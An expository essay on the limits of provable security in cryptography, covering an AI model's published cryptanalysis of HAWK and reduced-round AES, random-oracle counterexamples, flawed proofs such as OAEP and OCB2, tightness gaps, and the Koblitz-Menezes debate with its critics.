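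Outsiders could check this result easily, because the released program recovers a HAWK-256 key and then signs a message that HAWK's reference software accepts. Anthropic had sent the attack to the designers in June. On 29 July, the day after publication, they confirmed that it roughly halves the block size an attacker needs (the dimension in the table) and withdrew HAWK from the competition. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn by its submission team. Before the withdrawal, The Hacker News looked for an independent run of the full key recovery and did not find one. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor's blog, reports that a cryptographer on NIST's mailing list confirmed the result within about five hours. The designers' confirmation is stronger evidence, since they had a strong reason to look for a mistake.

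HAWK-512 no longer reaches NIST's lowest security level, which corresponds to about 2¹⁴³ gates, the estimated number needed to search AES-128's keys. The designers could have restored the security level by doubling the parameters, but they said this would make HAWK uncompetitive. To reach that level, a user would need HAWK-1024, whose public key and signature together take up about as much space as those of ML-DSA-44, which NIST has already standardized.

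The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the attack extends well-known tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics. Other people had come close with the same tools. The group of Cong Ling, whom Saarinen (2026) quotes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, had published a related dimension-halving method at a conference that year. On 25 June Ling and three colleagues had conjectured that a different attack recovers HAWK keys in polynomial time. Saarinen spent two days programming that attack with AI assistance and found that a crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials in dimension 8 and in none of 51 in dimension 16. One of the heuristics supporting the conjecture was wrong. In August Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely linked to lattice cryptography, and by the middle of the month three other researchers had proved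 that it could not work.

Claims that an assumption has failed therefore need checking too, and this takes time even when a model does the mathematics. But the HAWK attack changes how much confidence a period of study should give us in an assumption. Green argues that too few people have analysed even the older public-key problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. HAWK had been public for nearly four years and had passed two rounds of review. One model improved on all of that work in less than three days. If strong models repeatedly attack an assumption and fail, that should eventually make us more confident in it. For now, such failures are hard to count because companies mostly announce the attacks that work.

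### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's second result is an attack on AES-128 cut down from ten rounds to seven. The best earlier attacks of this type look up values in a very large stored table of partial calculations. At one stage the attacker has to try 256 possible values for an unknown byte. Mythos Preview found a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that stays the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker doesn't have to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with other improvements Anthropic estimates the attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures running time.

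According to Green, the faster attack needs about 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts encrypted under one key. The target would have to perform about 65,000 encryptions for every operation the attacker performs. The improvement reduces only the number of operations, and Green calls it a modest gain on work from 2013.

Nobody can run this attack in full, so Anthropic ran a complete version against a small AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key, measured the separate parts for the real cipher and projected the total. Two of its researchers, who were not cryptographers, took nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was correct. The estimate may well hold up, but it has not been confirmed in the way that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack on HAWK. The full AES-128 still has a security margin of three rounds. Anthropic also reported a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of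 another cipher, LEA, and improvements of less than a factor of ten against SHA-1 and Salsa20.

### Random oracles

HAWK's proof relies on another idealisation, which is also used in the proofs of many practical schemes. It treats the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random value for each new input and the same value whenever that input is repeated. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed in 1993 that designers prove a scheme secure in this model and then replace the oracle with a real hash function.

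The random oracle model restores the security proof for Rabin's signatures. Hashing each message before taking a square root stopped an enemy from choosing the number whose root the signer reveals, but it also stopped the solver from using a forger to factor. In the model, the forger has to ask the solver for every hash value, so the solver can choose the answers. With *N* = 77 again, suppose for simplicity that every hash value is a square modulo 77. When the forger asks for the hash of a message, the solver secretly picks 10 and answers 23, the remainder when 10² is divided by 77. If the forger wants a signature on that message, the solver returns 10. If the forger instead produces its own signature, say 45, the solver has two different roots of 23 and can factor 77 as in Rabin's proof. A real enemy cannot do this, because a real hash function is fixed in advance and nobody can choose a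 root and then make a message hash to its square.

No actual hash function is a random oracle, because actual hash functions, such as SHA-256, can be written down as programs. Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed in 1998 that, because of this difference, a scheme that is secure with a random oracle can be insecure with an actual hash function. In outline, they modify a secure signature scheme so that the signer first checks whether the message is a program that outputs the hash of its own text when given that text as input. If it is, the signer reveals the private key.

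The rule is harmless with a random oracle, because the program's output is fixed before the oracle picks a random 256-bit value, and the two match with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. With SHA-256, the attacker submits the source code of SHA-256 and receives the key. The same attack works on any other hash function that replaces it, so the scheme is insecure with every real function even though it is provably secure in the random oracle model.

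Nobody would build a signer that gives away its key in this way, and Koblitz and Menezes regard such examples as too contrived to matter. In a 2015 retrospective on the model, they argued there was no evidence that needing a random oracle in a proof indicates a real weakness in the protocol. They also gave cases in which designers who avoided random oracles ended up with weaker schemes. They worry more about proofs that ignore the details of a particular mathematical group, as Lindell's analysis of Bluetooth ignored the coordinates of points.

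### Proofs of false statements

In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack on a protocol that people had built. The protocol uses the Fiat-Shamir transform, a 1986 technique that turns an interactive proof into one that needs no back-and-forth between prover and verifier.

Suppose a server has run a long computation and wants to convince a client that the result is correct. The server first commits to its data by sending a short hash of it. The client then picks a random number *r*, and the server must show that its claim holds at *r*. For example, if the correct result is the formula *x*² and the server claims 3*x* − 2, the two agree only at 1 and 2, so if *r* is drawn from 2¹²⁸ numbers, the false claim will almost certainly fail. Under Fiat-Shamir, the server calculates *r* itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. Anyone can then check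 the result later without talking to the server, and if the hash function were a random oracle, the server could not steer *r* to a value where a false claim passes.

Khovratovich and colleagues put the hash function inside the computation. The program computes the commitment to its own data and hashes it as the client would, which gives it *r* while it is still running. It can then produce a wrong result whose error is zero at exactly that *r*, and the proof passes. This works for any choice of hash function. They also showed that for any program and any desired output, they could write a second program that always behaves like the first, together with an accepted proof that it gives the desired output. A reviewer could not detect this by testing only the program's behavior.

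The attack targeted a standard protocol based on one that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2008. Companies have used versions of it to verify computations for blockchains. This weakens Koblitz and Menezes's position, since an ordinary protocol with a proof in the random oracle model accepted false statements. The program used in the attack is still contrived. But while designers can refuse to build a strange signature scheme, an attacker who is allowed to submit programs will submit whatever works. This makes the attack a realistic threat on a blockchain where anyone can add code.

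The damage seems limited to systems of that kind. Many signature schemes, including ML-DSA, also use Fiat-Shamir, but they hash the attacker's message and never run it. A system can also block this particular attack by accepting only programs too simple to compute the hash function. The record that Koblitz and Menezes point to still stands for signatures and encryption, but an engineer whose system verifies programs written by strangers should not rely on it.

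## Errors in proofs and guarantees too weak to use

Even with a fitting definition and a sound assumption, a proof may contain a mistake. A correct proof can also guarantee so little that it doesn't rule out any realistic attack on keys of practical size. OAEP, the RSA format that replaced the one Bleichenbacher attacked, had both problems.

### OAEP

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP in 1994. The sender adds a run of zeros to the message *m*, picks a random string *r*, and computes two strings with the hash functions G and H:

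*s* = G(*r*) ⊕ (*m* followed by zeros) and *t* = H(*s*) ⊕ *r*,

where ⊕ is XOR, the bit-flipping of the one-time pad. She joins *s* and *t* and encrypts the result with RSA. The receiver undoes RSA, recovers *r* as H(*s*) ⊕ *t*, removes G(*r*) from *s*, and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing.

The proof had to show that an attacker gains nothing by having other ciphertexts decrypted. The solver has no private key, so it must answer those requests another way. Bellare and Rogaway treated G and H as random oracles, which lets the solver see every input the attacker asks about. If an attacker makes up a ciphertext without asking for G(*r*), random bits appear where the zeros should be, and with 128 zeros the receiver accepts with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. So every valid ciphertext should come from an *r* and an *s* that the solver has already seen, and the solver can find the message by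 trying all the pairs.

This overlooks the ciphertext the attacker is trying to read. The referee made it, so the solver never saw its *r*. Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) showed how an attacker might exploit this. It replaces RSA with a function that leaves *s* readable and hides *t*, but lets anyone flip chosen bits of the hidden *t*. The attacker flips some message bits in *s* to get *s*′, then flips *t* wherever H(*s*) and H(*s*′) differ. This leaves *r* and the zeros unchanged, so only the chosen message bits change. The attacker has the new ciphertext decrypted, flips the bits back and reads the original message, without asking for G(*r*).

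RSA does not leave *s* readable, so this is not an attack on RSA-OAEP. Nobody knows whether a function with the properties Shoup needed exists. But Bellare and Rogaway's theorem was supposed to cover every one-way trapdoor function, and Shoup proved that no standard black-box reduction can establish it. By then OAEP was the industry standard for RSA encryption.

Shoup found a proof for RSA with exponent 3, and *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2004) extended the result to every exponent. An attacker must ask for H(*s*) to learn anything, so a successful attacker's questions include *s*, the upper and larger part of the number encrypted with RSA. To recover the rest, the solver runs the attacker twice, first on the original ciphertext and then on that ciphertext multiplied by αᵉ for a random α. The second encrypted number is α times the first,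 so once the solver knows the upper part of each, the two missing lower parts satisfy a linear equation modulo *N*. Both are small, so normally only one pair fits, and the solver can find it quickly. This argument uses the algebra of RSA, which the original proof did not. Shoup remarked that RSA-OAEP turned out to be secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

The new proof gives a much weaker guarantee than the old one was thought to give. Running the attacker twice roughly squares its chance of success, so an attacker who succeeds once in a thousand tries gives a solver that succeeds about once in four million. The solver also has no way to identify which of the attacker's questions contained *s*, so it has to test every pair of questions from the two runs. An attacker who computes 2⁶⁰ hashes leaves 2¹²⁰ pairs, and at about 2³⁰ steps each the solver needs 2¹⁵⁰ steps. Factoring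 a 1,024-bit number, the usual size at the time, takes only about 2⁸⁰. A solver slower than factoring doesn't contradict the hardness assumption, so the theorem doesn't rule out such an attacker at that size.

*Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* (Boldyreva, 2009) cites an estimate that a meaningful guarantee would require keys of four to five thousand bits, which would make decryption about 64 times slower. The paper recommends applying RSA only to *s* and sending *t* in the clear, a small change that others had already proposed. The proof's RSA solver can then test each candidate for *s* separately by encrypting it and comparing the result with the ciphertext. With this change the proof loses almost nothing, even against an attacker who sees many ciphertexts.

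### OCB2

Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004. It encrypts and authenticates a message in one pass, and ISO, the international standards body, adopted it in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu reviewed its proof for educational purposes and found a small flaw. They believed the design was sound and tried several times to repair the proof, but found a way to forge messages instead. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) reports that the forgery needs only one encrypted message.

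The simplest version takes a few lines of algebra. The sender encrypts a number used only once to get a secret value *L*, then derives the masks 2*L*, 4*L* and so on, using a kind of multiplication for which 2*L* ⊕ 4*L* = 6*L*. Let E be the block cipher under the secret key, and let *len* be the constant that encodes the length of a full last block. A two-block message *m*₁, *m*₂ becomes

*c*₁ = 2*L* ⊕ E(2*L* ⊕ *m*₁) and *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ E(4*L* ⊕ *len*).

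A one-block message *m* becomes *m* ⊕ E(2*L* ⊕ *len*), with the tag E(6*L* ⊕ *m*).

Suppose the attacker knows a two-block message whose first block equals *len*, the number 128. He sends the receiver a one-block ciphertext, *c*₁ ⊕ *len*, with the same one-time number. Since *c*₁ is 2*L* ⊕ E(2*L* ⊕ *len*), the receiver decrypts this to 2*L* ⊕ *len* and expects the tag E(6*L* ⊕ 2*L* ⊕ *len*), which is E(4*L* ⊕ *len*). The sender used this value to hide *m*₂, so the attacker can compute it as *c*₂ ⊕ *m*₂ and send it as the tag, and the receiver accepts a message that nobody sent.

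OCB2 relied on a theorem about masked ciphers that holds only if no mask is used in two different ways. In OCB2, 2*L* masks both the input and the output of E in a middle block, but only the input in a last block. An honest sender never does both, because each one-time number is used for only one message, which has one length, but a forger can choose a different length for the same number.

Two weeks after this result became public, another researcher announced the first steps towards reading messages, and three days later a third announced full decryption. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) combined the three reports in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* and understood that ISO was already removing the scheme from its standards. A repair adds one XOR per message but is incompatible with existing OCB2 software. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying" and noted that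 the related OCB3 seemed safe. These attacks don't work on OCB3, but *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* (2024) reports a small flaw in its proof too. If the one-time numbers (nonces) are shorter than six bits, an attacker can break both secrecy and authentication until the user changes the key.

OAEP lost part of its guarantee and OCB2 lost all of it, although each error was one unjustified step in a long proof. When Shoup announced the gap in OAEP's proof, nobody could tell from the proof alone whether OAEP was safe with RSA, because that depended on algebra the proof did not mention. Koblitz and Menezes therefore advise readers to assume that a flaw in a proof allows a practical attack until someone shows otherwise.

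### Ten flawed proofs

They also list ten notable proofs, all for schemes of practical importance, in which someone later found an error.

| Subject of the proof | Proof published | Error explained |
|---|---|---|
| OAEP | 1994 | 2001 |
| Signature schemes (Coron) | 2002 | 2012 |
| Identity-based encryption | 2003 | 2005 |
| GCM authenticated encryption | 2004 | 2012 |
| HMQV key agreement | 2005 | 2007 |
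| CBC-MAC and EMAC authentication | 2005–2006 | 2016 |
| Triple encryption | 2006 | 2009 |
| XLS encryption | 2007 | 2014 |
| Tweakable encryption | 2007 | 2015 |
| Random oracles and ideal ciphers | 2008 | 2011 |

Four of the ten errors were found within three years, and the other six took seven years or more. Koblitz and Menezes count seven of the proofs as appearing at Crypto or Eurocrypt, the field's most prestigious conferences. Their table names those venues for only six, but the identity-based scheme, which they list under a journal, first appeared at Crypto in 2001. The consequences varied. XLS was completely insecure, and its designers withdrew it. The CBC-MAC proof held with a weaker bound. Some versions of HMQV were open to an attack that an older protocol had prevented with a check. HMQV's designer had removed the check because his proof did not seem to need it.

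Koblitz and Menezes blame the way cryptographers publish. Researchers need many papers, and conferences set strict deadlines for writing and reviewing them. The proofs usually go into an appendix that reviewers are not expected to read. Reviewers get no credit for a paper, so few want to spend weeks checking somebody else's reduction. The main preprint server received fewer than four cryptography papers a week in 2002 and about 24 a week in 2018. In the 2006 paper that contains the triple encryption proof on the list, Bellare and Rogaway warned that many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable".

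We cannot estimate how often proofs fail from this list, because Koblitz and Menezes chose the examples and do not say how many proofs they passed over. The list does show that, at least in that period, five years without a challenge was weak evidence that a proof from a top conference was correct. A cipher that goes unbroken for five years has usually withstood attempts to break it, whereas a proof may go unchallenged for that long because nobody read the appendix.

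### Proofs checked by computer

A computer can check a proof. The cryptographer writes the scheme, the attack game and each step of the argument in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Such a program would have rejected the step in OAEP's proof that generalized from ciphertexts the attacker made to all ciphertexts. The early tools disappointed Koblitz and Menezes. In 2006 researchers reported an automatic proof, using 14,800 lines of code, for a very simple signature scheme, but Koblitz found that it formalized an intuitive argument and contained no reduction.

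Researchers using these tools have since found errors that others missed. In 2023 Manuel Barbosa and colleagues found a gap that affected several published proofs while they were formalizing a proof for Dilithium, the signature scheme that NIST later standardized as ML-DSA. They wrote a new argument, showed that the claimed security level still held, and checked a version of the proof by computer. In 2024 José Bacelar Almeida and colleagues published a computer-checked proof for ML-KEM, the new encryption standard, along with two programs. They proved that both programs match the specification and that their running time doesn't depend on the secrets.

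The third standard, SLH-DSA, came from a signature scheme called SPHINCS+. Its first proof relied on an assumption from an earlier paper that almost certainly fails in practice. Chris Peikert pointed this out and noted that a simple patch would weaken the guarantee by a factor of about 2⁶⁰. The designers revised the proof, but in 2020 other researchers found a different flaw. A new proof followed in 2022, and a machine-checked version in 2024. By the end of that year, all three standards that NIST had published in August had such proofs. The machine-checked proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA assume that the attacker queries random oracles one input at a time, whereas a quantum computer could query a real hash function on many inputs at once.

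The program cannot check whether the formal description matches the world. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues verified an implementation of TLS 1.2 in 2013, but their model left out timing, which AlFardan and Paterson exploited the same year. Several teams, some using automated tools and others working by hand, analyzed the TLS 1.3 option in which two machines authenticate each other with a key they already share. In March 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron still found an attack on it.

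If servers A and B share one key and either can open a connection to the other, an attacker can make A connect to itself. When A opens a connection to B, the attacker sends A's messages back to A, as though B were opening its own connection. A answers correctly because it has the key, and the attacker returns those answers too. A then accepts the connection as one to B. If A sends B an order to delete an old backup, A deletes its own backup instead. The models behind the proofs did not cover a machine that uses the same key both to open and to accept connections. Giving each direction its own key prevents the attack.

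### The tightness gap

A proof with no errors can still give a very weak guarantee. Let *T* and ε be the attacker's running time and chance of success, and *T*′ and ε′ the solver's. Koblitz and Menezes define the tightness gap as

*T*′ε / (*T*ε′).

A reduction's tightness gap is the solver's average work per success divided by the attacker's. Rabin's reduction has a gap of about 2. If the gap is 2⁴⁰ and the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁸⁸ steps.

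Full-domain-hash signatures, the simple scheme in the 2006 automatic proof, show how such a gap arises. The signer hashes the message to a number as large as the RSA modulus and publishes its *e*-th root. Each number has only one *e*-th root for that modulus, so the solver cannot compare two different roots as it did with Rabin's signatures.

In Bellare and Rogaway's reduction, the solver must find the *e*th root of a number *y*. It picks one of the forger's hash queries at random and answers it with *y*. For every other query it picks some *x* and answers *x*ᵉ, so that it can supply the signature *x* if the forger requests it. The solver succeeds if the forger forges a signature on the message whose hash it set to *y*. With *q* hash queries the chance of this is 1/*q*, so the gap is a factor of about *q*. An attacker can compute hashes on its own machines, so 2⁶⁰ queries is realistic. If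 the RSA problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof then guarantees only that forging takes about 2⁶⁸.

Jean-Sébastien Coron improved this by planting *y* in many answers. The solver answers some questions with *x*ᵉ*y*, and dividing a forged root of that number by *x* gives the root of *y*. The solver cannot sign the planted messages, so it must not plant too many. If the forger asks for *S* signatures and the solver plants *y* in one answer out of *S*, the solver can sign every requested message with probability about 0.37, and the forgery is on a planted message with probability 1/*S*. The gap is then about 2.7*S*. Every signature has to come from the victim, so 2³⁰, about a billion, is a generous allowance for *S*. Without any change to the scheme, the guarantee rises to about 2⁹⁸, or slightly less with the factor of 2.7.

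### Theorems without numbers

Many proofs are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as keys grow without limit and give no figure for any particular key size. Koblitz and Menezes worked out what some of them guarantee in practice. One theorem, about a generator of random-looking bits based on factoring, seemed to justify extracting nine bits per step with a 768-bit modulus. When they put those numbers into one of the best available versions of the theorem that give exact figures, it guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was less than a large negative number, so it ruled out no possible attack.

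They and their colleagues did the same with a theorem that often appears in arguments for lattice cryptography. Oded Regev proved that anyone who can solve typical cases of learning with errors, a problem about linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors, can solve the hardest cases of a certain lattice problem with a quantum computer. For one reasonable choice of sizes, they found that solving the lattice problem this way takes 2⁵⁰⁴ times as many steps as solving learning with errors. The theorem therefore shows that learning with errors takes 2¹²⁸ steps only if the lattice problem takes 2⁶³². No one has seriously studied how hard the lattice problem is at the level of approximation the theorem uses. The designers of ML-KEM, which relies on a structured version of learning with errors, chose its key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need.

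MQDSS signatures were easier to forge than the scheme's designers claimed, because the designers had ignored such a gap. The security proof assumed that systems of quadratic equations are hard to solve, but it was asymptotic, so it didn't determine what parameter sizes to use. The designers chose sizes based on the fastest known methods for solving the equations, and claimed 128 bits of security for one version submitted to NIST. In August 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature for that version in about 2⁹⁵ operations, without solving any equations.

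A signature in that version has 135 rounds. In each round, a hash determines a first challenge with 31 possible values and then a second with two. A forger who guesses either challenge correctly can pass the round. The designers had counted the attempts needed to guess for all the rounds together, but Kales and Zaverucha split the work into two stages. The forger first tries inputs until about 40 of the first challenges match his guesses, which takes roughly 2⁸⁸ attempts. He keeps those and varies the rest until the second challenges match in the other 95 rounds, which takes 2⁹⁵ attempts. Because he does the stages one after the other, the total is the sum of the two numbers, not their product. The attack is consistent with the asymptotic theorem, since it still takes exponential time.

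### Weak proofs and weak schemes

Cryptographers who defend loose reductions reply that the gap usually comes from the method of proof and is weak evidence about the scheme. The history of full-domain hash supports their view. Its guarantee rose by 30 bits because Coron thought of a better solver, and nobody has published an attack that exploits either gap. In 2002 Coron also published a proof that no reduction could do substantially better, which is the second entry in the table of flawed proofs. In 2012 Saqib Kakvi and Eike Kiltz showed that this proof does not apply to RSA as people use it, and they gave a reduction with almost no gap, although it relies on a stronger assumption than the hardness of RSA.

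A preference for tight proofs can also mislead designers. If all users of an elliptic-curve system share one curve, there is a tight proof that finding some user's private key is as hard as finding a particular user's. No tight proof is known if everyone picks a different curve. Koblitz and Menezes think it defies common sense to conclude from this that sharing a curve is safer.

But some gaps correspond to attacks. Suppose that a million users each authenticate the same message with their own 128-bit key. An attacker who computes the tag under a guessed key can compare it with all million tags at once, and so finds some user's key about a million times sooner than if there were only one user. The standard reduction from many users to one loses the same factor. Until somebody finds a better proof or an attack, a designer cannot know whether her gap corresponds to an attack. If she wants the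 proof to guarantee the security she is aiming for, she has to choose larger keys. For full-domain hash with Coron's bound, that means an RSA problem with nearly 160 bits of security, which by NIST's figures needs a key between 3,072 and 7,680 bits long.

Koblitz and Menezes report that standards bodies generally do not do this. They describe one apparent exception, in the internet standard for Schnorr signatures. In 2002 researchers published a tight proof that these signatures are as safe with many users as with one. In 2015 Bernstein found a mistake in the proof and showed that a tight proof was possible if signers included their public key in the hash. The standard now requires this. But the usual proof that Schnorr signatures are secure for a single user also has a large tightness gap, which this requirement does not change.

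## Koblitz and Menezes's critique and the replies to it

In 2004 Koblitz and Menezes objected to more than errors and loose guarantees. Writing for mathematicians outside cryptography, they called the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics "of limited relevance" to the field. They softened this to "often of limited relevance" in the 2007 journal version. Several leading cryptographers replied, some angrily.

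### What the critics claim and concede

Koblitz and Menezes object to what people conclude from reduction proofs, not to reductions themselves. They call the idea of reductions "elegant and powerful", and they say that Bleichenbacher's attack would have failed if web servers had used an RSA format with a proof of chosen-ciphertext security.

Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument" partly because "proof" suggests certainty. "Proof" also suggests something long and technical that only specialists can follow, so outsiders do not try. This matters more in cryptography than in most of mathematics, because people in government and industry have to decide how far to trust the result.

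Koblitz and Menezes also criticize authors for being inconsistent. A typical paper presents its proof as an advantage over rival schemes, then recommends key sizes that would make sense only if the reduction were tight. With the key sizes usual in 2004, the best reduction for Schnorr signatures guaranteed only that a forgery takes about 2³² steps, which a home computer can do in minutes. They want authors either to recommend key sizes that the proof justifies or to say openly that it doesn't justify the ones they chose.

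Finally, Koblitz and Menezes disagree with Bellare, who had written that designing basic ingredients, such as ciphers, is an art, but that designing protocols from them can be a science because designers can check their work with reductions. Koblitz and Menezes reply that both are arts, because choosing a definition, an assumption and an acceptable gap takes judgment, and experts disagree about all three. In their 2019 overview, they still rely on cryptanalysis and careful engineering for much of the confidence in a system's security.

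### Shoup's claim

Shoup (1998), in *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters*, made a strong claim for security proofs. In his account, people who design schemes without proofs add random padding and a few hash functions until they feel good about the result, deploy it, wait for someone to break it, and then add more. With a reduction, he wrote, the only way to break the scheme is "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem. Period."

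This is right about the attacks in the definition, including those nobody has thought of, but wrong about a deployed system, where an attacker can do things the definition leaves out, as the attacks on TLS and Bluetooth showed. Shoup's recommendations also depended on more judgment than "Period" suggests. His first choice was the scheme he had designed with Ronald Cramer, which adds to ElGamal a value that lets the receiver reject badly formed ciphertexts. He said they had "concocted" it so that they could prove a theorem about it, and it took about twice as much computation as ElGamal. Its proof assumes that, given *g*ˣ, *g*ʸ and a third number, nobody can tell whether the third is *g*ˣʸ. His second choice was OAEP, although he considered the argument for it heuristic because it used random oracles. Three years later he found that the argument also had a gap.

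Shoup (2000) stated the claim more carefully. A proof with random oracles gives strong evidence that it is hard to break a scheme without breaking its underlying assumption, but only a proof without random oracles shows that this is impossible.

### The attacker acts second

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called the critique "reactionary", but he also gave an argument for proofs that applies to any adversarial field. Most disciplines study normal behavior or known departures from it. A cryptographer's opponent acts after the design is finished and looks for situations the designer didn't expect, so the designer's intuition is a poor guide to what the attacker will try. Goldreich concluded that a designer may make assumptions about the attacker's computing power but not about the attacker's strategy.

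This is a good reason to distrust a designer who feels that a step is harmless. But the attacker also acts after someone has written the security definition, which records that person's beliefs about what attackers can do and see. The 2011 proof for TLS assumed that decryption would not reveal why it failed, but in 2013 attackers inferred the reason by measuring how long decryption took to fail.

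Goldreich answers that people should then blame the definition, not the proof. He thinks that what cryptographers proved changed more in the 1980s than their use of proofs did. For example, a definition might require only that nobody can find the secret key. A "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged provably meets this definition, so the definition is useless.

This answers the critics logically, but in practice it moves the difficulty to the definition, and no proof can establish that a definition is the right one. Goldreich accepts that the choice of a basic model rests on intuition. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), a blog post by the theorist Richard Lipton, describes a definition that failed. A colleague had a formula meant to express that his operating system had no leaks. Lipton proved that every function satisfies the formula, so proving it would have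 established nothing about the system. The colleague said they would have to find another formula.

### Simple assumptions

Since every proof needs an assumption, a skeptic may ask why cryptographers do not simply assume that the scheme is secure. Goldreich replies that people can judge a simple assumption much better than a complicated one. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof could show that a map can be colored with three colors without revealing any part of the coloring. When researchers first defined these proofs, they doubted that any existed for hard problems, and students still react the same way. People believe in them because of a theorem that they exist if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, an assumption that almost everybody finds easier to believe.

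This is the defenders' strongest argument. A track record can justify confidence in a cipher, because the cipher exists and people can attack it, but a track record cannot show whether an unfamiliar kind of object is possible at all. Koblitz and Menezes mostly discuss encryption and signatures, where designers had plausible schemes before they had proofs.

The argument works only when the assumption is simple, and the defenders disagree about which assumptions are. Shoup considered the assumption behind the Cramer-Shoup scheme well studied, but Goldreich is uneasy about it. Koblitz and Menezes distrust it too, because the corresponding problem is easy in some related mathematical settings. Goldreich rejects that reason because related problems can differ enormously in difficulty. For example, factoring whole numbers seems to be hard, while factoring polynomials is easy.

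### Whether one bit matters

Goldreich also accuses the critics of basing their confidence on proofs they don't respect. He says they take a scheme with a proof, change it slightly, and claim that the changed scheme must be secure too.

For example, full-domain-hash signatures have a tightness gap because the solver must guess which message the forger will choose. In 2003 Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang removed the guess by having the signer put one extra bit in front of each message before hashing. The signer picks the bit unpredictably but always uses the same bit for the same message. Each message then has two possible versions, and the solver can prepare them so that it can sign one and would learn the RSA root from a forgery of the other. The forger can't tell which is which, so about half of all forgeries help the solver, and the gap falls to about 2.

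Koblitz and Menezes conclude that the extra bit is unnecessary, because nobody seriously believes that leaving it out makes forgery a billion times easier. Goldreich asks how they can be so sure when the known proof depends on that bit.

Kakvi and Kiltz's later reduction for plain full-domain hash suggests that the critics' intuition has held up well in this case. In OCB2, however, the repaired scheme differs from the one that anyone could forge by a single XOR per message, so a designer who dismissed the difference as too small to matter would have been badly wrong. Goldreich says he would not object if the critics offered the security of the changed scheme as a separate conjecture. That conjecture would then need its own record of failed attacks, which full-domain hash has and a new variant does not.

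### What an awkward proof still rules out

Damgård's *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* is calmer. *My take on the Koblitz affair* (2007), a post on Scott Aaronson's blog, calls it the best place to start. Damgård agrees that "provable security" is a misleading name and lists nearly the same limits as Koblitz and Menezes, but he disagrees with them about what to do next.

Damgård first argues that even a loose reduction is useful, because design errors usually lead to attacks that avoid the hard problem altogether. Bleichenbacher's attack was one of these, and it did not help anyone invert RSA in general. The figures support Damgård's argument. The attack took about 2²⁰ ciphertexts, so if the scheme had had a reduction with a gap of even 2⁴⁰, the attack would have given a way to invert RSA in roughly 2⁶⁰ steps. That is far fewer than the 2⁸⁰ steps that factoring a 1,024-bit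 key was thought to take, so a scheme with that reduction could not have been open to the attack unless RSA itself was weak. But the argument covers only fast attacks, and the forgery against MQDSS was slow enough to be consistent with the proof.

Damgård also argues that designers should aim for a reduction from the start, because an ingredient that seems to serve only the proof may be what stops an attack nobody has noticed. His example is an attacker who records a day's encrypted traffic on a network and then breaks into the computers one at a time, choosing each based on what he has read so far. The attacker can obviously read the messages sent to those computers. It seems equally obvious that he learns nothing about the other messages, because each computer has its own key.

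The usual way of proving this fails because the solver has to show the attacker some ciphertexts before it knows the messages. If the attacker later breaks into a machine and takes its key, those ciphertexts must decrypt to the real messages, but the solver can no longer change them. Researchers solved the problem with "non-committing" encryption, which lets the solver decide afterwards what a ciphertext contains. The known versions need several exchanges and new keys for every message, so in practice people use ordinary encryption. Damgård thinks this is a legitimate choice if they understand that they are taking a risk. He treats the need for non-committing encryption as an open question, though a critic might call it a pointless complication. His view is hard to fault, since nobody had shown whether it was necessary.

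Koblitz and Menezes say that the schemes that are provably secure in the random oracle model but fail with every real hash function are contrived. They even argue that if leading experts try to discredit the model and produce only artificial cases, their failure is evidence for it, much as failed attempts to factor large numbers are evidence that factoring is hard. Goldreich replies that some researchers, himself included, never looked for natural cases.

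Jesper Buus Nielsen found a natural-looking scheme that loses a security property when any real hash function replaces the random oracle. The sender encrypts a random number *r* with the receiver's public key, hashes *r*, and XORs the hash with the message. With a random oracle this is non-committing, because the solver can send random bits and choose the hash of *r* later to match any message. Nielsen proved that no real scheme in which the sender just sends one ciphertext can be non-committing, whatever hash function it uses. His scheme refutes the claim that such examples always look artificial, although Damgård describes no way to use the loss to read a message.

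### The quarrel in the *Notices*

The dispute became personal after Koblitz (2007) published *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography* in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. The journal printed letters from five prominent theorists. Wigderson, in *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, called the charges baseless. Katz wrote of "snobbery at its purest", but in *The Koblitz Controversy* (2007) he acknowledged that Koblitz's earlier papers with Menezes contained some valid points. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Mathematicians vs. Cryptographers* (2007), did not dispute Koblitz's complaint that cryptographers use the term "provable security" much too often.

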